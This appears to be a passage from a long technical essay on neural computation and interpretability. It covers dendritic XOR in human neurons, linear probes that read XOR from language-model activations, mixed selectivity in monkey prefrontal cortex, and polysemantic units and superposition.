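It is also unclear how distinctive human dendrites are. *High-fidelity dendritic sodium spike generation in human layer 2/3 neocortical pyramidal neurons* (2022) reports recordings from this cell type in humans and rats. In both species, excitatory input to the dendrites set off spikes that depended on sodium channels, which suggests that the two species integrate strong inputs in similar ways. The review *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* contrasts this result with Gidon's report of briefer calcium spikes in humans, and calls for more research. The disagreement is a reason not to treat the calcium spikes as the standard behaviour of human cortical cells, though it doesn't refute them.

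### From the dendrite to the cell's output

In *Neuronal XOR computation requires temporally activated synaptic information*, Li, Sun and Zang (2026) asked whether the soma could also produce XOR, and whether the effect would persist with irregular input. They simulated three human layer 2/3 cells with different branching patterns but the same electrical properties, using Gidon's mechanism for the calcium spikes in the dendrites. Each synapse received its own random sequence of signals. They called the result XOR-like when either pathway alone made the cell fire but both together did not.

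The proposed explanation is depolarization block, in which too much excitation keeps the voltage so high that the cell can't produce more spikes. In the model, a calcium spike is larger when it starts from a lower voltage. When one pathway is active, the dendrite's voltage drops between spikes, so the next spike is large. When both are active, the voltage stays high and each new spike is small. This sustained voltage then spreads to the soma and blocks firing there too. Without the calcium mechanism, the voltages from the two pathways added up.

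Li and colleagues repeated three versions of the simulation 20 times each, with different random inputs, at average rates of 10 and 40 signals per second per synapse. The complete XOR-like pattern appeared in at least 18 of the 20 runs in every condition. It did not depend on whether the synapses were clustered on one branch or spread over several, and the other two cell shapes gave the same result.

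The XOR-like pattern disappeared when all the synapses of a pathway were active once, at the same moment. The voltage jumped and fell back before a block could develop. This synchronous input differed from the input at 40 signals per second in amount as well as timing, because at that rate each synapse is active about 36 times during the 0.9 seconds of stimulation. The simulation at one signal per second is a better comparison, because each synapse is active about once on average, but at a random time. The dendrite still produced the pattern there, although it needed more synapses, so timing does seem to matter apart from the amount of input.

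It is unclear how much this adds to the evidence about real brains. Gidon's calcium mechanism has the shrinkage built in, with a spike's strength falling by a factor of e for every 11.7 millivolts above its threshold. The simulations show that this assumption is enough to silence a whole cell under sustained input, but they can't confirm the assumption. Li and colleagues describe 40 signals per second as strong sustained input, unlike typical background activity. They also say that the link between block and the full XOR-like response comes from the model and needs direct tests in living neurons. Their abstract calls the mechanism "universal and robust", which is a stronger claim than three model cells of one type can justify.

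Even without any block, a dendrite can compute functions that are not linearly separable. Li and colleagues cite a 2013 paper on this by Cazé, Humphries and Gutkin, *Passive dendrites enable single neurons to compute linearly non-separable functions*. For example, a cell might have two branches that each saturate, so a second active input on the same branch adds nothing. If the cell fires only when both branches are active, it computes "(x₁ or x₂) and (x₃ or x₄)". No threshold unit can do this, because the "yes" inputs (1,0,1,0) and (0,1,0,1) add up to (1,1,1,1), as do the "no" inputs (1,1,0,0) and (0,0,1,1). The two-branch cell still cannot compute XOR, because extra excitation never silences it.

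### Ability, use and description

Step 1 of the argument from XOR fails for the SiLU and gated units of current language models, and perhaps for some human neurons. In a network of such units, the support for step 3 has to come from the argument from a shortage of units instead of from XOR.

A unit that can compute XOR may be doing something else. For example, an idealised cell might fire when its total input is at least 1 and less than 3, with two pathways that each contribute the same amount when active.

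| Input from each active pathway | Neither active | One active | Both active | Function |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | silent | silent | fires | and |
| 1.2 | silent | fires | fires | or |
| 2 | silent | fires | silent | XOR |
| 4 | silent | silent | silent | always "no" |

The four rows describe the same cell and differ only in the strength of its inputs. In simulations by Li and colleagues with 140 active synapses, the soma fired when each synapse received 10 signals per second but was blocked at 40. The behavior of an artificial unit also depends on the range of its inputs. A SiLU unit whose weighted sum is always well above zero behaves almost like a ReLU unit, because the sum never reaches the dip. Determining which function a unit computes therefore requires knowing both its trained weights and the inputs that actually occur. Recordings from behaving animals have a related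 ambiguity, because a cell's response to a combination of task variables, known as mixed selectivity, may originate in its own dendrites or in the cells that feed it.

Richer units complicate step 4, the claim that nobody can understand a network by reading its units one at a time. A single richer unit can compute what would otherwise take several threshold units, but its activity is harder to interpret. A threshold unit is silent when it gets too little input. The unit in the third row of the table is also silent when it gets too much, and an observer who sees only the output can't tell which happened. Experiments on such a cell can mislead too. Cutting one excitatory pathway while both are active makes the cell start firing, which would normally suggest that the pathway was inhibitory. A SiLU unit's output is also ambiguous, though less so, since weighted sums of −0.48 and −2.56 both give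 an activation of about −0.18.

Researchers can get around this in artificial units, because they can read the weighted sums before the nonlinearity as easily as the activation after it. They can then describe a gated unit by saying what each of its two sums measures and how the unit combines them. If one sum measures whether the text is in French and the other whether it mentions a dog, the unit is still quite easy to interpret. The equivalent in a neuron is to place a second electrode on the dendrite. In Gidon's recordings, the electrode at the soma detected the fall in firing, and the one on the dendrite showed the shrinking spikes that explained it.

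Whether this still counts as reading a single unit depends partly on how a unit is defined. In *Beyond LIF Neurons on Neuromorphic Hardware*, Ward and Rhodes (2022) built a simplified version of Gidon's model for chips that simulate spiking neurons, and they report that it can solve XOR. The model has one compartment for the dendrite and one for the soma, so it resembles a small network with its own layer. Full models of human neurons are much harder to simplify. Shapira and colleagues describe a test in which researchers trained deep networks to imitate detailed models of single cells. At every depth tested, with 128 units per layer, the networks predicted the human cell less accurately than the rat cell. The test measures how hard a cell is to imitate, which is not quite the same as how hard it is to describe, but a short description that predicted the cell's firing would also have made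 the cell easy to imitate.

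## When XOR can be read from a layer

A layer can encode XOR without having a unit for it. In the OR/AND network, the "or" unit's activation minus the "and" unit's is 0, 1, 1 and 0 on the four inputs. A linear probe trained on this layer would learn this subtraction, which the output unit also performs. Since a probe is a weighted sum with a cutoff, the theorem about threshold units applies to it too, and it can recover XOR only from a layer that has already done some of the computation, though possibly a very small part.

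### The missing term

Let a and b be two features, each 1 when present and 0 when absent. Their sum counts how many are present, so it is 0, 1, 1 or 2. XOR has the same values except in the last case, where it is 0 instead of 2. Subtracting 2 in that case alone gives

a XOR b = a + b − 2(a AND b)

A probe that can already read a and b therefore lacks only the AND term. Suppose some unit has the activation r₀₀ when neither feature is present, r₁₀ when only a is, r₀₁ when only b is, and r₁₁ when both are. On these four cases its activation is

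r = r₀₀ + (r₁₀ − r₀₀)a + (r₀₁ − r₀₀)b + c(a AND b), with c = r₁₁ − r₁₀ − r₀₁ + r₀₀

The number c is the interaction, the amount by which the response to both features differs from the sum of the separate responses. If c is zero, the unit's activation is a weighted sum of a and b plus a constant, so it adds nothing to what a and b already provide to the probe. If c is nonzero, the probe can subtract the other terms and divide by c to obtain a AND b.

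| Unit | Neither | a only | b only | Both | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU(a + b) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| ReLU(a + b − 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU(a + b − 0.1) | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| ReLU(a − b) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| SiLU(a + b) | 0 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 1.76 | 0.30 |

ReLU(a + b) doesn't help because a + b is never negative, so the ReLU leaves it unchanged. ReLU(a + b − 1) equals the AND term, and XOR is a + b minus twice that value. Four of the five units make XOR readable, although none of the five computes it.

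A nonzero c lifts one corner of the square of inputs out of the plane of the other three. The four points are then in general position in three dimensions, so a probe can recover all 16 Boolean functions of a and b. With two units, the points lie in a plane, and by Cover's formula a line separates at most 14 of the 16 labellings, so a two-unit layer that makes XOR readable always makes some other function unreadable. A probe on the OR/AND layer, for example, can't recover a or b, because the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) produce the same activations.

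### Weak interactions and noise

Dividing by a small c magnifies any noise in the unit's activation. Suppose a probe reads a and b exactly, but other things in the input make the third unit's activation vary randomly, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The noise in the estimate of XOR then has a standard deviation of (2/c) × 0.05, which is 0.1 for ReLU(a + b − 1) and 1 for ReLU(a + b − 0.1). With the cutoff halfway between 0 and 1, the first estimate is wrong less than once in a million times and the second is wrong 31% of the time.

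The probe could score higher than 69% without the third unit, because "or" needs only a and b and agrees with XOR in three of the four cases. If the four cases are equally common, a probe for XOR therefore has to beat 75%, not 50%, before its accuracy shows an interaction between a and b.

Many weak interactions can make up for this. XOR can be read as accurately from a hundred units with c = 0.1 and independent noise as from a single unit with c = 1, because averaging a hundred activations divides the noise by ten. (Noise that the units share doesn't average out.) XOR may then be clearly readable from a wide layer even though each unit departs only slightly from a plain sum.

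### Mixed selectivity in monkeys

Neuroscientists study the same interaction in brain cells. A cell has linear mixed selectivity if its response is a weighted sum of several task variables. If no weighted sum fully accounts for the response, the cell's mixed selectivity is nonlinear. Cells with nonlinear mixed selectivity are common in the prefrontal cortex and hard to describe individually.

In 2013 Mattia Rigotti, Stefano Fusi and colleagues argued that these cells are useful because they let a simple readout do more. They analysed recordings from 237 cells in the lateral prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. On each trial a monkey saw two different objects in sequence, chosen from a set of four, and had to remember the objects and their order through a delay. In recognition blocks it then saw a test sequence and released a bar if the sequence matched. In recall blocks it saw three objects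 and had to look at the two correct ones in order. The four possible first objects, three possible second objects and two tasks made 24 conditions. One cell responded when object C came first, and responded more strongly in the recognition task.

Rigotti's team estimated the dimension of the population's responses, meaning the number of axes needed to locate the 24 average response patterns, one for each condition. Noise makes the axes hard to count directly, so the team used linear classification. The 24 conditions can be labelled "yes" or "no" in 2²⁴ ways, about 16.8 million. The team estimated how many of these labellings a linear classifier could reproduce on trials it had not seen, and took the base-2 logarithm of that number as the dimension. In the delay after the second object, the estimate levelled off near the maximum of 24 as they included more cells. For simulated cells that each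 responded to a single variable, with the same amount of noise, the estimate stayed below 8.

Two details weaken the figure of 24 a little. The analysis adds artificial cells to the 237 recorded ones, made by swapping the object labels of real cells. The logarithm is also more a score than a literal count of dimensions, since in Cover's noise-free setting 24 points in general position in only 17 dimensions already allow more than 99% of the labellings. Neither detail undermines the comparison with the simulated cells, because the gap there is very large.

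The team then removed each cell's ordinary selectivity for the task by adding noise until its average response was the same in both tasks. A decoder could still recover the task from the population, but only later in the trial, once the monkey had objects to remember. A description of each cell based on its average responses would have missed this information, because averaging hides the differences each cell still showed between the tasks in particular conditions.

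Some evidence also suggests that monkeys rely on the interactions. In recall trials that ended in an error, a decoder could identify both objects as accurately as in correct trials, but the dimension was lower. This difference in dimension remained when the team removed the linear part of each cell's response, but was no longer significant when they removed the nonlinear part. This is a correlation, so a lapse of attention might have caused both the errors and the lower dimension.

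Nonlinear mixing by itself is easy to produce. In a simulated network with fixed random connections, *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex* found a significant interaction in 99.9% of 1,000 units. But *Hebbian-inspired rewiring of a random network replicates pattern of selectivity* (Lindsay, Rigotti and colleagues, 2014) reports that models with fixed random inputs only partly explain the mixed selectivity in recordings from monkeys doing a task of this kind.

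Mixing can also make individual stimuli harder to recover. Emin Orhan and Wei Ji Ma (2015) analysed how well a population can encode several stimuli at once when each cell's response combines them. Some common ways of combining stimuli made the individual ones much harder to recover, usually doing more damage than a large increase in noise. For example, if one cell responds with 0.6a + 0.4b and another with 0.4a + 0.6b, then a is three times the first response minus twice the second. With equal, independent noise in the two cells, this estimate of a is 3.6 times as noisy as the response of a cell devoted to a. The mixing gives no benefit in return, because both cells have c = 0 and XOR remains unreadable. If the cells mix in more different proportions, such as 0.9 to 0.1 and the reverse, the estimate is only 1.13 times as noisy.

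*Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* reports a more favourable result. Mixed codes can make the encoding of information more reliable, even for readouts that aren't linear. The paper therefore predicts that the brain uses them widely, and not only in tasks that need a complicated readout. The two results seem compatible, because the effect of mixed selectivity on a readout depends on how the cells mix the variables. Cells that all blend two variables in similar proportions make them hard to tell apart, whereas a nonlinear mixture can move the responses to different combinations further apart.

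### XORs of unrelated features in a language model

In January 2024 Samuel Marks tested whether something similar happens in language models. Rohin Shah had suggested that when models represent two features, they often also represent the XOR of the two, even when there is no obvious reason to, though he didn't expect this to hold for every pair. Marks thought the idea implausible and set out to refute it.

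He used LLaMA-2-13B, a model from 2023, and statements about which country a city is in. Half of the statements contained "not", as in "The city of Chicago is not in Madagascar." Marks put "Alice:" in front of some statements and "Bob:" in front of the others. Each statement then had three features: whether it began with "Alice", whether it contained "not", and whether it was true. He took the residual stream after layer 14 at the final full stop, trained linear probes on 80% of the statements and tested them on the rest. (Strictly, the residual stream is not a layer of units, but the argument about c applies to any list of numbers.)

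In every case Marks checked, a linear probe for the XOR had perfect or nearly perfect accuracy, even for the XOR of "begins with Alice" and "contains not", which has no apparent use. "Or" would give only 75%, so the activations must contain a substantial AND term. Accuracy was measured on held-out statements, which is essential because the training set had only about 2,400 statements and the residual stream has 5,120 dimensions. By Cover's theorem, a probe could therefore have fitted almost any labelling of the training set.

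Marks saw two difficulties if the pattern were general. The first is that the number of readable features would grow exponentially, because n features have about 2ⁿ XORs of two or more of them. A theorem by Jürgen Forster implies that making every such XOR readable takes at least 2^(n/2) dimensions, if all combinations of the features occur. For 25 features that is about 5,800 dimensions, more than a layer of LLaMA-2-13B has. Some XORs of many features must therefore be unreadable, even if the XOR of every pair is readable.

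The other difficulty is that probes usually generalise better than they would if the layer stored a XOR b as strongly as a and b. Suppose it stores all three along perpendicular directions of equal strength, and someone trains a probe for a on texts where b is always absent. In those texts a XOR b equals a, so the probe gives both directions equal weight. When b is present, a XOR b is the opposite of a, so the two contributions cancel and accuracy drops to 50%. In Marks's own data, however, a probe for truth trained on "Alice" statements worked well on "Bob" statements, although transfer from statements without "not" to statements with it was poorer.

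The likely answer is that the XOR directions are weaker. If the XOR direction is half as strong as the direction for a, the probe in this example still classifies every case correctly after b changes, though its margin falls to 60% of what it was. Marks's data fit this. "Contains not" and "begins with Alice" lay along the first and third principal components, two of the directions in which the activations vary most, while their XOR appeared only from the sixth component onwards.

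### Why the XORs are there

The people who replied to Marks offered several explanations, which all reduce to a nonzero interaction c but differ on where c comes from.

One reply proposed that the XOR comes from interference. The model may use some of the same attention heads to detect "Alice" and "not", so the two words compete for a limited amount of attention. The pattern the model writes for "Alice" would then differ slightly when "not" is present, and any systematic difference of this kind is an interaction. If so, nothing in the model computes the XOR as such, and the XOR direction should be weak.

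XOR may also be readable by chance, since a deep network applies many nonlinearities in sequence and some direction in the result may happen to separate it. To test this, Marks shuffled the weights within each of LLaMA's parameter arrays, which kept their general statistics but destroyed what the model had learned. He took the results as evidence against chance. One respondent objected that a scrambled model shouldn't be expected to have good general representations, so the comparison provides little evidence. Some probes on the shuffled model also scored below 50%, which Marks traced to a dependence between the training and test statements. Another respondent passed artificial features through untrained random ReLU networks and found that XORs became readable provided each feature appeared redundantly in the input, as the averaging argument predicts.

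The third family of explanations is that the computation is useful. Shah pointed out that with a, b and a XOR b along three independent directions, later layers can read any Boolean function of a and b as a weighted sum. Some XORs are clearly useful, since whether one of the statements is true is the XOR of "the city is in that country" and "the statement contains not". It is harder to think of a use for "Alice" XOR "not". Marks leaned towards an indirect version, in which the model computes many useful features that each correlate slightly with a AND b, and a probe adds them up. Later theoretical work strengthened the case that readable XORs are a by-product, including a theorem that a wide enough random layer makes all pairwise ANDs readable.

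Attempts to repeat the result were less successful. One person tried the XOR of "Alice" and the sentiment of Amazon reviews in a different, internal model. Probes for the separate features scored above 90%, but the XOR probe reached at most 75%, depending on the layer. Another respondent reported that in Pythia-70m, a much smaller model, probes beat 75% only at the last layer and at one training checkpoint, step 16,000. The respondent noted that a probe computing only OR would score about 75% on the XOR task.

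That comparison is slightly unfair to the Amazon result. "Or" reaches 75% only if the probe reads both features perfectly. If it reads each with 90% accuracy and independent errors, "or" matches the XOR only 66% of the time. A score of 75% could therefore reflect a weak interaction, though it is far below the nearly perfect accuracy Marks found.

### Probes on untrained networks

Later work makes chance a more serious explanation than it looked in 2024. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, restate a classical result that a wide enough random network makes almost any smooth target linearly readable. To measure how wide the network has to be in a simple case, they turned two hidden quantities into 256 random wave-shaped inputs, passed these through a small ReLU network, and trained a linear probe to recover the quantities. With about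 100 hidden units, the probe did as well on an untrained network as on a trained one.

Kutluozen and colleagues distinguished the two networks by reversing the prediction, using the two quantities to predict the activations. These predictions explained 99% of the variance in a network trained with a penalty on large weights, but only about 20% in the random one. Most of the random network's activity was curvature that the probe did not use. In six pretrained vision models, results from the same tests fell between these extremes. Marks's observation about principal components is an informal version of this test, and it suggests that the XOR of "Alice" and "not" accounted for little of the activity.

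These results are consistent with the shuffled-weights control. In the simulation, only the two hidden quantities varied. Text given to a language model also varies in many other ways, which adds noise for a probe. A probe may therefore be able to read an interaction in the simulated network but miss one of the same size in a language model. For the same reason, a random-network control is informative only if it also includes how well probes recover a and b.

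*Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) shows that a good probe can be misleading. It tests whether a transformer trained on a problem with a known formula contains the formula's intermediate results. Linear probes recovered them very well, explaining 96% of the variance for one quotient. But many of these results were already substantially decodable before training, when the network could not have been carrying out the formula.

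The evidence is better where the task requires XOR. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) trained small transformers on Rule 150, which updates each cell in a row of zeros and ones to the XOR of itself and its two neighbours. A linear probe for this XOR was at chance after one early layer and reached 98.4% accuracy after the next. The model's output step, applied to the intermediate activations, gave the correct value in at most 3% of cases before that second layer and in all cases after it. Unlike the XOR of "Alice" and "not", this XOR appears at a specific layer, and the network's output depends on it.

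### Decoding, computing and using

The OR/AND network is a simple proof that a feature can be decoded from a layer even if the network doesn't use it. Changing one output weight turns it into a network for "or" with the same hidden layer. A probe on that layer therefore recovers XOR with perfect accuracy in both networks, though only one of them uses XOR, and no improvement to the probe could reveal that difference.

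XOR can be readable from a layer even if no unit in that layer computes it. In the OR/AND network, none of the hidden units computes XOR, but the output unit does. A threshold or ReLU unit can compute XOR only if XOR is already linearly readable from its inputs, so earlier units must supply the interaction, and the later unit combines their outputs. A SiLU or gated unit can do both steps itself.

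| Claim | Evidence it needs | Evidence that is not enough |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A probe can decode XOR | Accuracy on new inputs clearly above 75%, with the four cases equally common, and above the same probe's accuracy on arbitrary labels | Accuracy on the training inputs, or a score between 50% and 75% |
| A unit computes XOR | The unit's own activation separates the XOR cases on new inputs, and its input weights explain how | A combination of several units that separates them |
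| The network uses XOR | Changing the activations along the XOR direction, while the readings of a and b stay the same, changes the output as XOR predicts | An accurate probe, or a change that also disturbs a or b |

Marks's experiment supports the first claim for the features he tested, but he did not try to establish the other two. On the scale of Shi and colleagues, his probes reach the second level, at which a decoder of a stated kind can recover the feature accurately, while use of the feature belongs at the fifth level.

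This matters for step 4 of the argument from XOR. A person who read every unit in a wide layer might never write down "Alice XOR not", even though a probe can find it. If the network doesn't use that XOR, the explanation is not at fault for omitting it, since a probe can also decode many things that are present only by accident. If later layers do use the XOR, the person has to combine the unit descriptions with the output weights, as in the "but not" network. This was easy with two units but may not be practical with thousands of weak interactions, in which case the number of units is a greater obstacle than XOR itself.

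A probe's failure to decode a feature is weak evidence that the feature is absent. A layer with one unit for a and another for b fully determines a XOR b, but a linear probe can't recover it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a nonlinear probe that recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than linear probes in several languages. However, a probe with its own hidden layer can compute XOR from a and b, so its success shows only that the layer contained a and b.

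Researchers guard against this with a control task, in which the same probe has to learn arbitrary labels. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), a small nonlinear probe for the colour of objects would have looked successful without this control. Its top ten guesses included the right answer 82% to 88% of the time in six models, but it scored 88% to 99% on the control task.

The same paper examined directions that make a model perform a task when added to its activations. In 10 of 72 combinations of model and task, such a direction steered the model, but the standard linear decoders could not recover the answer from the activations. The nonlinear probe recovered it in five of those ten cases, and no decoder recovered it in the other five. These cases don't prove that the model normally uses such directions, since it may respond to an added direction without relying on it in ordinary operation.

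## Polysemantic units and superposition

A probe can find a feature in a layer that has no unit for it. People who read units one at a time also often find units that respond to several features. In the best-known example, Chris Olah and colleagues reported in 2020 that a unit in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They found no subtle property that the three have in common. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes similar units in ResNet50, another image classifier. One is highly active on pictures of lipstick and wild boars, and another on clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks.

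A unit is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated features. This is close to the distributed representations that Geoffrey Hinton, James McClelland and David Rumelhart described in 1986, in which each unit takes part in representing many things. In the same collection, Paul Smolensky treated units and concepts as two coordinate systems for the same activity, and noted that the two descriptions match exactly only if the network is linear.

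The word "unrelated" makes the definition depend partly on the observer. A person who had never heard of monocots might call a unit polysemantic for responding to onions, orchids and bamboo, although all three belong to that group of plants. In language models, a unit may be active for both "financial bank" and "river bank" because it detects the word "bank" before the word's meaning has been resolved. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) argues that shared word forms explain most of what the usual metrics count as polysemanticity, and attributes only a small remainder to superposition. Word forms can't explain the lipstick unit, though, because an image classifier takes images as input, not text.

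### Overlap and recovery

Polysemanticity is an observation about one unit, whereas superposition is a claim about how a layer stores a set of features. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, define it by two conditions:

1. Interference: the direction of every feature in the set overlaps with that of at least one other. Two directions overlap if their dot product, the sum of the products of their matching entries, isn't zero.
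2. Recoverability: one decoder, meaning a function from the activation vector to feature values, recovers every feature in the set to within a chosen tolerance.

R² measures how well a decoder recovers a feature. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the decoder's mean squared error to the feature's variance, so it is 1 for perfect recovery and 0 for a decoder that always predicts the feature's average. Superposition is linear for features that a linear decoder recovers well enough, and nonlinear for features that require a nonlinear decoder.

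Shi and colleagues work through three cases that show what each condition excludes. In all three cases, the activation vector is the sum of the feature directions, each multiplied by its feature's value.

| Directions | Dot product | Recovery | In superposition? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two at right angles, turned 45° from the units | 0 | always exact | no |
| Two opposite directions on one axis | −1 | by ReLU, unless both features are active | yes, if the features are rare |
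| Three in a plane, 120° apart | −½ | by ReLU, if one feature is active | yes, if the features are rare |

In the 45° version of the earlier French and dog example, the feature directions are (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), so each unit responds to both features and is polysemantic. The features are not in superposition, because their directions are orthogonal.

Suppose a single number h = f₁ − f₂ stores two features, each of which is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. The decoder takes ReLU(h) for the first feature and ReLU(−h) for the second. It makes a mistake only when both features are active, because h is then 0 and both appear absent. R² is therefore 1 − p/(1 − p), which is about 0.95 if each feature is active 5% of the time and 0.99 if each is active 1% of the time. The best linear decoder reaches only ½ however rare the features are, because half of the variance of h comes from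 the other feature. With p at 5%, storing f₁ exactly and always decoding f₂ as 0 gives a total squared error of 0.05, while storing both in h and using the ReLU decoder gives only 2p² = 0.005.

The three directions at 120° add another kind of error. If only one feature is active, with value t, its own reading is t and the other two are −t/2, which the ReLU turns into 0, so recovery is exact for any t. If two features are active with value 1, each of their readings is 1 − ½ = ½, so the decoder identifies the right features but halves their values. If all three are equally active, the directions add up to zero and the activation vector is the same as for an empty input, so no decoder can distinguish the two cases.

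The two conditions do not require more features than dimensions. Two directions at 60° in a plane satisfy both, although the plane has room for two perpendicular ones. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) instead require the feature directions to be linearly dependent in *Toy Models of Superposition*, which made the term standard. Feature directions are always linearly dependent when features outnumber dimensions. Shi and colleagues keep the two-part definition and separately count the recoverable features per dimension. For rare features, that count is 2 on the single axis and 1.5 in the plane. Only a count above 1 shows that a layer holds more features than it could store along perpendicular directions.

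### Days of the week

The account so far gives each feature one direction, but some features in language models don't fit it. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) looked for such features by grouping similar directions from sparse autoencoders and reconstructing the model's activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the reconstructions for the days of the week lay in order around a circle, as did those for the months.

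No single direction can represent the order of the days of the week when they lie on a circle. Going around the circle, the reading along any one direction rises and then falls, so days on the rising side get similar readings to days on the falling side. Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into two statistically independent parts or into parts that are never active together. A feature made up of latitude and longitude could be split this way. For the days in GPT-2, the two coordinates shared at least 0.95 bits of information however the researchers rotated them.

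A unit can still detect a single day. Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1. Projecting onto the Tuesday direction gives 1 for Tuesday, 0.62 for Monday and Wednesday, and less for the other days, so a threshold unit with a cutoff of 0.8 is active only for Tuesday. Seven such units could each have a clean description, and a person who read only those descriptions might never notice that the days are arranged in a circle.

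Whether the days of the week are in superposition depends on what counts as a feature. If each day is a yes/no feature, they are, because the seven directions overlap in a plane and a ReLU decoder can recover any one of them. If the days together form a single two-dimensional feature, they needn't overlap with anything. Engels and colleagues choose the second description and redefine superposition as the storage of many such low-dimensional features in nearly perpendicular subspaces. They also report that models use these circles to solve problems such as adding days, and support this with interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. A circle alone would be weaker evidence, since Prieto and colleagues obtained one for the months from word counts, before training any network, because words for neighbouring months tend to occur in the same texts.

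### When training produces superposition

Elhage and colleagues asked whether a network would learn to share dimensions if nothing in its design told it to. Their model compresses a list of n feature values x into m numbers and then tries to restore the list:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The columns of W are the feature directions. Each feature is usually zero and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The training loss is the squared error, with more weight on more important features.

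With five features and two dimensions, how the model stored features depended on how often they were active. When they were always active, the model stored the two most important ones at right angles and ignored the rest. When each was zero 80% of the time, it stored four features as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. An otherwise identical model without the ReLU always stored only the most important features, one per dimension.

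The loss explains the difference. For the linear model it is roughly

Σ Iᵢ(1 − |wᵢ|²)² + Σ Iⱼ(wᵢ · wⱼ)²

where wᵢ is the direction of feature i, Iᵢ is its importance, and the second sum runs over pairs of different features. The first sum falls as the model stores more features, and the second is the cost of interference. In the linear model, storing more features than there are dimensions never pays. With the ReLU, and with only one feature active, the interference term becomes ReLU(wᵢ · wⱼ + bⱼ)². This is zero for any negative overlap, and a negative bias b can cancel small positive overlaps too. Interference then does its damage mainly when several features are active at once, which is rare if the features are sparse.

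*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) generalizes this argument. It starts with features in perpendicular directions, one per dimension, and adds another feature opposite an existing one. If the features are independent and each is active with a small probability p, the gain is of order p and the added error is of order p². Under these assumptions, a layout without superposition is therefore never the best.

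The change from one arrangement to another was abrupt. In models with two features and one dimension, Elhage and colleagues fixed the first feature's importance at 1 and varied the second's from 0.1 to 10, along with how often both features were active. The second feature was ignored, shared the dimension with the first, or took it over. In larger models with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the average share was half a dimension per feature over a wide range of frequencies, because the features formed opposite pairs. Triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons also appeared. Elhage and colleagues thought this geometry might be "too elegant to be true" and partly specific to their model, and they were unsure how much of their work would apply to real networks.

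The storage experiments are also limited as evidence about reading individual units, because the m numbers in h have no nonlinearity of their own and so resemble the residual stream more than the units of an MLP block. The experiments show that features can share dimensions, but they don't by themselves show that this sharing causes the polysemantic units in trained networks. In a 2026 conference talk, *The Inevitable Catastrophe of Neuronal Polysemanticity*, Ashour still describes that link as a hypothesis.

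### Harmful and helpful interference

In a wide layer, each pair of features needs to overlap only slightly. Shi and colleagues give a lower bound for d directions of length 1 in m dimensions: the squared dot products over all ordered pairs must sum to at least d(d − m)/m. The three directions at 120° reach this minimum of 1.5. For 100,000 features in 4,096 dimensions, the bound implies a typical overlap of at least 0.015. One active feature then disturbs the reading of another by about 1.5%, which is small enough to ignore. But if 1,000 others are active with independent signs, the disturbances add up to about 0.48, almost half the size of the signal.

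The required width also depends on the decoder. According to results that Shi and colleagues review, a single linear decoder that must work for every combination of k active features needs a width that grows nearly as fast as k². A decoder that searches for the sparsest explanation of the activations can succeed with a width roughly proportional to k, up to a logarithmic factor. This is another reason not to treat a low linear-probe score as proof that a feature is missing.

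These calculations treat interference as noise, which is reasonable only if the features are unrelated. Prieto and colleagues trained models like the one above to compress lists of which words from a 10,000-word vocabulary occurred in Wikipedia passages. The models often placed words that occur together in similar directions, so "December" raises the reading for "Christmas", which is usually correct. This arrangement also needs smaller weights. Filtering out interference with a ReLU takes a total squared weight of about d, one for each feature, whereas a linear projection onto the m main directions of variation takes only m. Clusters of related words were most distinct when the models had few dimensions or when training penalised large weights.

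In a simpler experiment with twelve features whose correlations formed a ring, ReLU models with fewer than six dimensions arranged the features in a circle. Models with six to ten dimensions arranged them in pairs pointing in opposite directions, and a model with twelve gave each feature its own dimension. The same features can therefore produce quite different units depending on the width of the layer. A unit that responds to both "December" and "Christmas" isn't strictly polysemantic, because the two are related.

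### Other causes of polysemantic units

If features outnumber units and every feature is stored, some units must respond to more than one feature. But a network with enough units for every feature can also have polysemantic units. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte and colleagues (2024) trace some of these to chance. The random initial weights may make one unit the best starting point for two unrelated features, and training then strengthens both connections. Regularisation and noise can each produce this effect.

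A rough calculation shows how common such accidents could be. If each of n features starts out closest to one of m units at random, any two features have a 1 in m chance of sharing a unit. With 256 features and 4,096 units, about eight pairs collide. In a model with a ReLU only at its output, a collision can last if one feature pushes the unit up and the other pushes it down, as happens in about half of the collisions. That leaves about four polysemantic units, even though there are sixteen units for every feature. The calculation assumes that the two features almost never occur together. If they often did, training would tend to separate them to reduce the resulting errors.

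These accidents can count as superposition under the two conditions of Prieto and colleagues, even though the layer has plenty of unused dimensions. Two features that push one unit in opposite directions overlap, and a ReLU decoder can recover both. Superposition in this sense describes how the features are arranged but doesn't explain why training produced that arrangement.

Polysemantic units can also result from a rotation, as in the 45° case. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* explains the ResNet50 units mainly by rotation. Rotation is a natural explanation in the residual stream, which has no privileged basis, so there is no reason to expect features to line up with its individual entries.

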